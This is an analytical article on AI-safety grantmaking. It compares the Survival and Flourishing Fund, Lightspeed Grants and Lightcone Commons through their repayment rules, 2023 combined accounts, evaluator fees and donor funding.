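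| What the next round decides | SFF Speculator's budget (multiplier of 3) | Commons grantor's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Allocates $120,000 and values the first $50,000 at $33,000 in first dollars | $249,000 | $200,000 |
| Allocates $50,000 and values it at $10,000 in first dollars | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Allocates nothing and sees no value in the grant | $150,000 | $150,000 |

On Commons, a grantor gets the same full $50,000 back whether the project barely made it into the round or was the best in it. Lightcone encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors who chose especially well and to repay part of the cost of near misses, but leaves both to the funders' discretion. Automatic repayment therefore gives grantors no reason to gamble on a dangerous long shot, since the most they can get back is what they granted. It also does less than SFF's formula to move money towards the people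 with the best judgment.

The Commons rule has another advantage when there are several funders. Suppose the grantor's $50,000 came from donor A, and in the next round A and an equally large donor B both want to give Beta at least that much. Each pays half of the first $50,000, all of which goes back into the budget A provided. A has helped Beta months early and still pays only $25,000, so A has less reason to play donor-chicken. This works only if B ranks Beta as though the early grant had never happened. If B leaves Beta off its list because Beta already has the money, A pays the full $50,000.

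## Shared money, separate evaluators and the combined 2023 accounts

In the second half of 2023, Lightspeed and SFF were both spending mainly Tallinn's money and had similar applicants. But they had different evaluators, as Habryka had said at the launch and SFF confirmed when it announced its results for that half-year.

SFF had six evaluators and named those who agreed to be named. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published the names of Lightspeed's five evaluators, so it's hard to tell whether their tastes differed much from SFF's.

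The two panels backed mostly different projects. Lightspeed recommended money for 95 recipients and SFF for 34, and only 11 were on both lists. Lightspeed's grants were also smaller, with a median of about $55,000 compared with about $188,000 at SFF. Eligibility probably explains a lot of this, since Lightspeed accepted individuals, and dozens of its grants are listed under an individual's surname. Even so, the same group could get very different amounts from the two rounds. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, got $16,154 through Lightspeed and $893,000 through SFF.

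### Lightspeed went first

With two panels spending Tallinn's money, both might have filled the same gap in a group's budget. To avoid this, Lightspeed settled its amounts first. According to SFF, its own evaluators and funders then decided on a total for each group, and SFF recommended whatever Lightspeed hadn't already covered. FAR AI received $472,577 from Lightspeed and another $404,000 from SFF, about $877,000 altogether. If SFF's evaluators and funders had thought $400,000 was enough, SFF would presumably have added nothing.

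This guarded against double funding, but it didn't split the cost as a single round would have. Lightspeed paid its full amount and SFF topped it up, which left Lightspeed's evaluators with less for their other choices and SFF's with more. Tallinn had little reason to mind, as he was providing most of the money either way. If the rounds had had separate donors, each group would have wanted the other to fund first, and they would have been playing donor-chicken again.

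SFF's round had a second funder, the Future of Life Institute, which gave $1.55 million, about half of it to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Lightspeed may have had other funders too, because SFF calls Tallinn Lightspeed's "largest" funder, but SFF lists all of Lightspeed's recommendations under his name. Habryka later said Lightspeed had distributed around $10 million, slightly more than SFF's figure, so either someone else gave a little or he was rounding up.

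### Adding up the two rounds

SFF included Lightspeed's grants in its announcement because Tallinn asked it to. Lightspeed had recommended $9.62 million and SFF $9.16 million, or $18.78 million together. Another $2.51 million had gone out early in grants that turned out to be larger than the recommendations, bringing the total to $21.29 million. SFF described the total as more than its estimate of $9–21 million, but its own recommendations were at the bottom of that range.

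The largest single part of the $2.51 million came from a gift by Tallinn. Before the round ended, he gave $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and SFF's process then recommended only $223,000 for it, a difference of $777,000. The other $1.73 million came from seven Speculation Grants. The largest excess among these was for SERI MATS, a training program for AI alignment researchers, which had been promised $885,000, while the two rounds together recommended about $346,000.

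SFF's table includes 12 Speculation Grants totaling $3.70 million, and nearly half of that money was more than the panels would have given. In 2025, the share was about 8%, or $0.59 million of $7.67 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Speculators may have become better at predicting the evaluators, but by then they were also making many grants of only $10,000 to $40,000, partly because applicants needed one to be sure of getting into the round. A small advance is much less likely to exceed the final recommendation.

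### Two tranches

Lightspeed's own $9.62 million came in two tranches. The first was $5.67 million, a little more than the $5 million Lightcone had announced, and the second was $3.95 million. Of the 95 recipients, 27 received money only in the second tranche, including Cavendish Labs, a research group that got $88,000, and the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which got $166,000. The second tranche also increased some earlier grants, such as that of Epistea, a Czech organisation, which went from $40,000 to $229,000.

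SFF doesn't explain why there were two tranches, but they fit Habryka's recollection that more money arrived late and led Lightcone to reverse some rejections.

The tranches also complicated the rule for subtracting Speculation Grants. A first-tranche grant stood regardless. SFF then compared the Speculation Grant with the second tranche and its own recommendation added together, and the applicant got whichever was larger:

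| Recipient | Lightspeed, first tranche | Lightspeed, second tranche | SFF recommendation | Speculation Grant | Total due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $0 | $76,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $275,000 |
| Lightcone | $0 | $0 | $410,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |

Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, kept its $438,000 from the first tranche. Its $275,000 Speculation Grant was larger than the remaining $55,000 and replaced it, for a total of $713,000. Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, had only a second-tranche recommendation, which its Speculation Grant replaced, for a total of $275,000.

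Orthogonal therefore got $220,000 more than Lightspeed's panel had recommended, although SFF's process recommended nothing. If the Speculation Grant had counted as an advance on both tranches, the total would have been $493,000. Perhaps Lightcone had already paid or promised the first tranche and didn't want to take any of it back. Setting Lightspeed's amounts first kept the two panels from accidentally overfunding a group, but it couldn't stop a Speculator from doing so.

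The same accounting slightly overstates what Lightspeed paid. Its $9.62 million total includes about $451,000 in second-tranche recommendations to four groups, all of which Speculation Grants replaced. Without those recommendations, the total is about $9.17 million.

Lightcone avoided a conflict of interest by recommending nothing for itself through Lightspeed. It got its $410,000 through SFF, including the $250,000 Speculation Grant. SFF was thus helping to support the organisation that had just set up a competitor to it. It continued to support Lightcone in 2025, when it recommended $1.311 million, including a $500,000 matching pledge. Main-track evaluators recommended all but $66,000 of the total.

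### Why there was no second round

Lightcone mentioned future rounds when it launched Lightspeed. A reader soon asked when the second round would start, and another replied that a prediction market gave it a 30% chance of happening before the end of 2024.

Habryka later said that funding was one of the big obstacles to running more rounds. Lightspeed had paid its five evaluators $20,000 each. It had also taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it his own, and distracted the rest of the organisation. He thought further rounds would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year.

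Some of that was the value of other work left undone, rather than cash. Habryka estimated that his time was worth about $700,000 a year to Lightcone, but he took no salary because he was donating more to the organisation than he would have earned. Lightcone still had to pay its other staff, and it had no funder for this work. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had said it would support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon afterwards that support ended too. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in 2022, was also suing Lightcone, and Habryka said the lawsuit "didn't combine very well" with distributing millions of dollars.

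This explanation is believable, but it doesn't account for why Tallinn didn't cover the cost himself. The $500,000 was only about 5% of what Lightspeed had distributed. A donor who wanted competition between grant programs might have thought that a reasonable price, unless he saw too little difference between Lightspeed and SFF.

### SFF's money after Lightspeed

SFF continued without its competitor, Lightspeed Grants. The yearly totals below are sums of the rounds listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for the 2025 figure, which comes from SFF's results for that year. The totals include money that SFF expected to be distributed after it announced each result.

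| Year | SFF | Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4 million | – |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | – |
| 2023 | $32.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | – |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | – |

The 2024 total includes $4.1 million from a separate round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into computer chips to help enforce or verify rules about how people use the chips.

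The 2025 total included $9.71 million in matching pledges, which made up most of the increase over 2024. Without them, the total was about $25.2 million, only slightly more than the year before. The pledges were partly meant to make SFF's grantees less dependent on it. A group that raises the matching money gains donors, but one that fails to may receive much less than SFF's headline figure.

For 2026, SFF estimated $20–40 million in grants. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* divided this into $14–28 million for the main round and $6–12 million for the three theme rounds. SFF said Tallinn would fund all four rounds, with results due in September for the main round and by the end of November for the theme rounds. SFF published these plans before Lightcone Commons launched in July.

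### Who pays for Commons

Commons began with a much broader group of funders than Lightspeed. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the announcement that opened the first round, said that Tallinn would provide $10 million if other funders matched it. Moskovitz was expected to give about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $3 million and $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund planned to give about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 between them.

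These amounts total at least $24.3 million, about 41% of it from Tallinn. The other donors' $14.3 million would comfortably meet his condition. But if Moskovitz had dropped out, the others would have given only $9.3 million, and Tallinn's $10 million would also have been in doubt unless someone gave more. So although Commons depended less on Tallinn than Lightspeed had, losing one other large donor could still have cost it more than half of its first round.

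Commons has a procedure for this kind of dependence. If one funder changes their budget or choices near the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their final grants. Funders then have two months to pay. Lightcone permanently bars those who don't pay from future rounds and tries to find replacements. That should make it safer for a donor to rely on someone else's half of a grant, though the ban will matter less to a donor who planned to take part only once.

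Funders could change or withdraw their money until the end, so the July list shows only what they intended to give. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had posted a report on the grants from its first round.

Other donors can attach their own programs to the platform. By November, applicants could enter through an Epistemics Fund sponsored by the non-profit research organisation Ought, as Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains. Their applications also went into the standard round, where other funders could support them. Mowshowitz expects many more donors to need something like this, because people with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI will be able to sell them when the companies go public, and most will be busy and know little about evaluating charities.

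### A fee, and evaluators who share in it

To pay for itself, Commons also charges funders 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators who recommended the grants. A 5% fee on Lightspeed's $9.62 million would have raised about $481,000, almost exactly what Habryka had said he needed each year. A $20 million round on Commons would bring Lightcone $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000, before discounts for large funders. With a round every three months, the platform could become a substantial source of income for Lightcone.

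A reader of Mowshowitz's post wondered why an organisation that always seemed close to bankruptcy was setting up a service for other people's donations. Part of the answer is that it needs the fee. Funders who are still worried about its finances can use Commons to choose their grants and then pay the recipients directly, though this doesn't lower the fee.

For evaluators, the fee is a bigger change. Lightspeed paid each of them $20,000 however much money they directed. On Commons, an evaluator has to direct $1 million to earn that much, and one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This rewards people whose judgment funders trust, and it may attract evaluators who couldn't otherwise spare the time. But it also gives evaluators more reason to tell funders what they want to hear, and they now earn less if they advise a funder to save money for a better opportunity.

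Commons and SFF now share some evaluators, too. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both evaluated for SFF in 2025 and signed up for the first round of Commons. Others on the list had more than one role. Caleb Parikh runs both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which were contributing money, and Habryka was an evaluator on his own platform. The same person may now evaluate an applicant for both SFF and Commons, so the second evaluation is less independent of the first than it was in 2023.

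### Did Tallinn's money move?

It isn't clear whether the $10 million Tallinn offered Commons was new money or money he would otherwise have given through SFF. The plans for 2026 suggest that at least some of it was new. SFF's estimate for its main round rose from $10–20 million in 2025 to $14–28 million in 2026, not counting the theme rounds. Mowshowitz wrote in July that SFF had more funds available this time and described Commons as complementing SFF.

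The 2023 figures give some reason for doubt. SFF distributed $21 million in the first half of the year. In the second half, it accounted for about $11.7 million and Lightspeed for $9.6 million, a total of $21.3 million. Tallinn may have had roughly that much to give in each half and divided the second amount between the two programs. Two half-years are weak evidence, though, especially since SFF distributed only $10 million in the second half of 2022.

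One $10 million gift to Commons wouldn't show whether Tallinn is moving money away from SFF. But if he gave that much every quarter, his gifts to Commons would total $40 million a year, as much as the top of SFF's estimate for all its 2026 rounds. He would then have to give far more than before or start moving money away from SFF.
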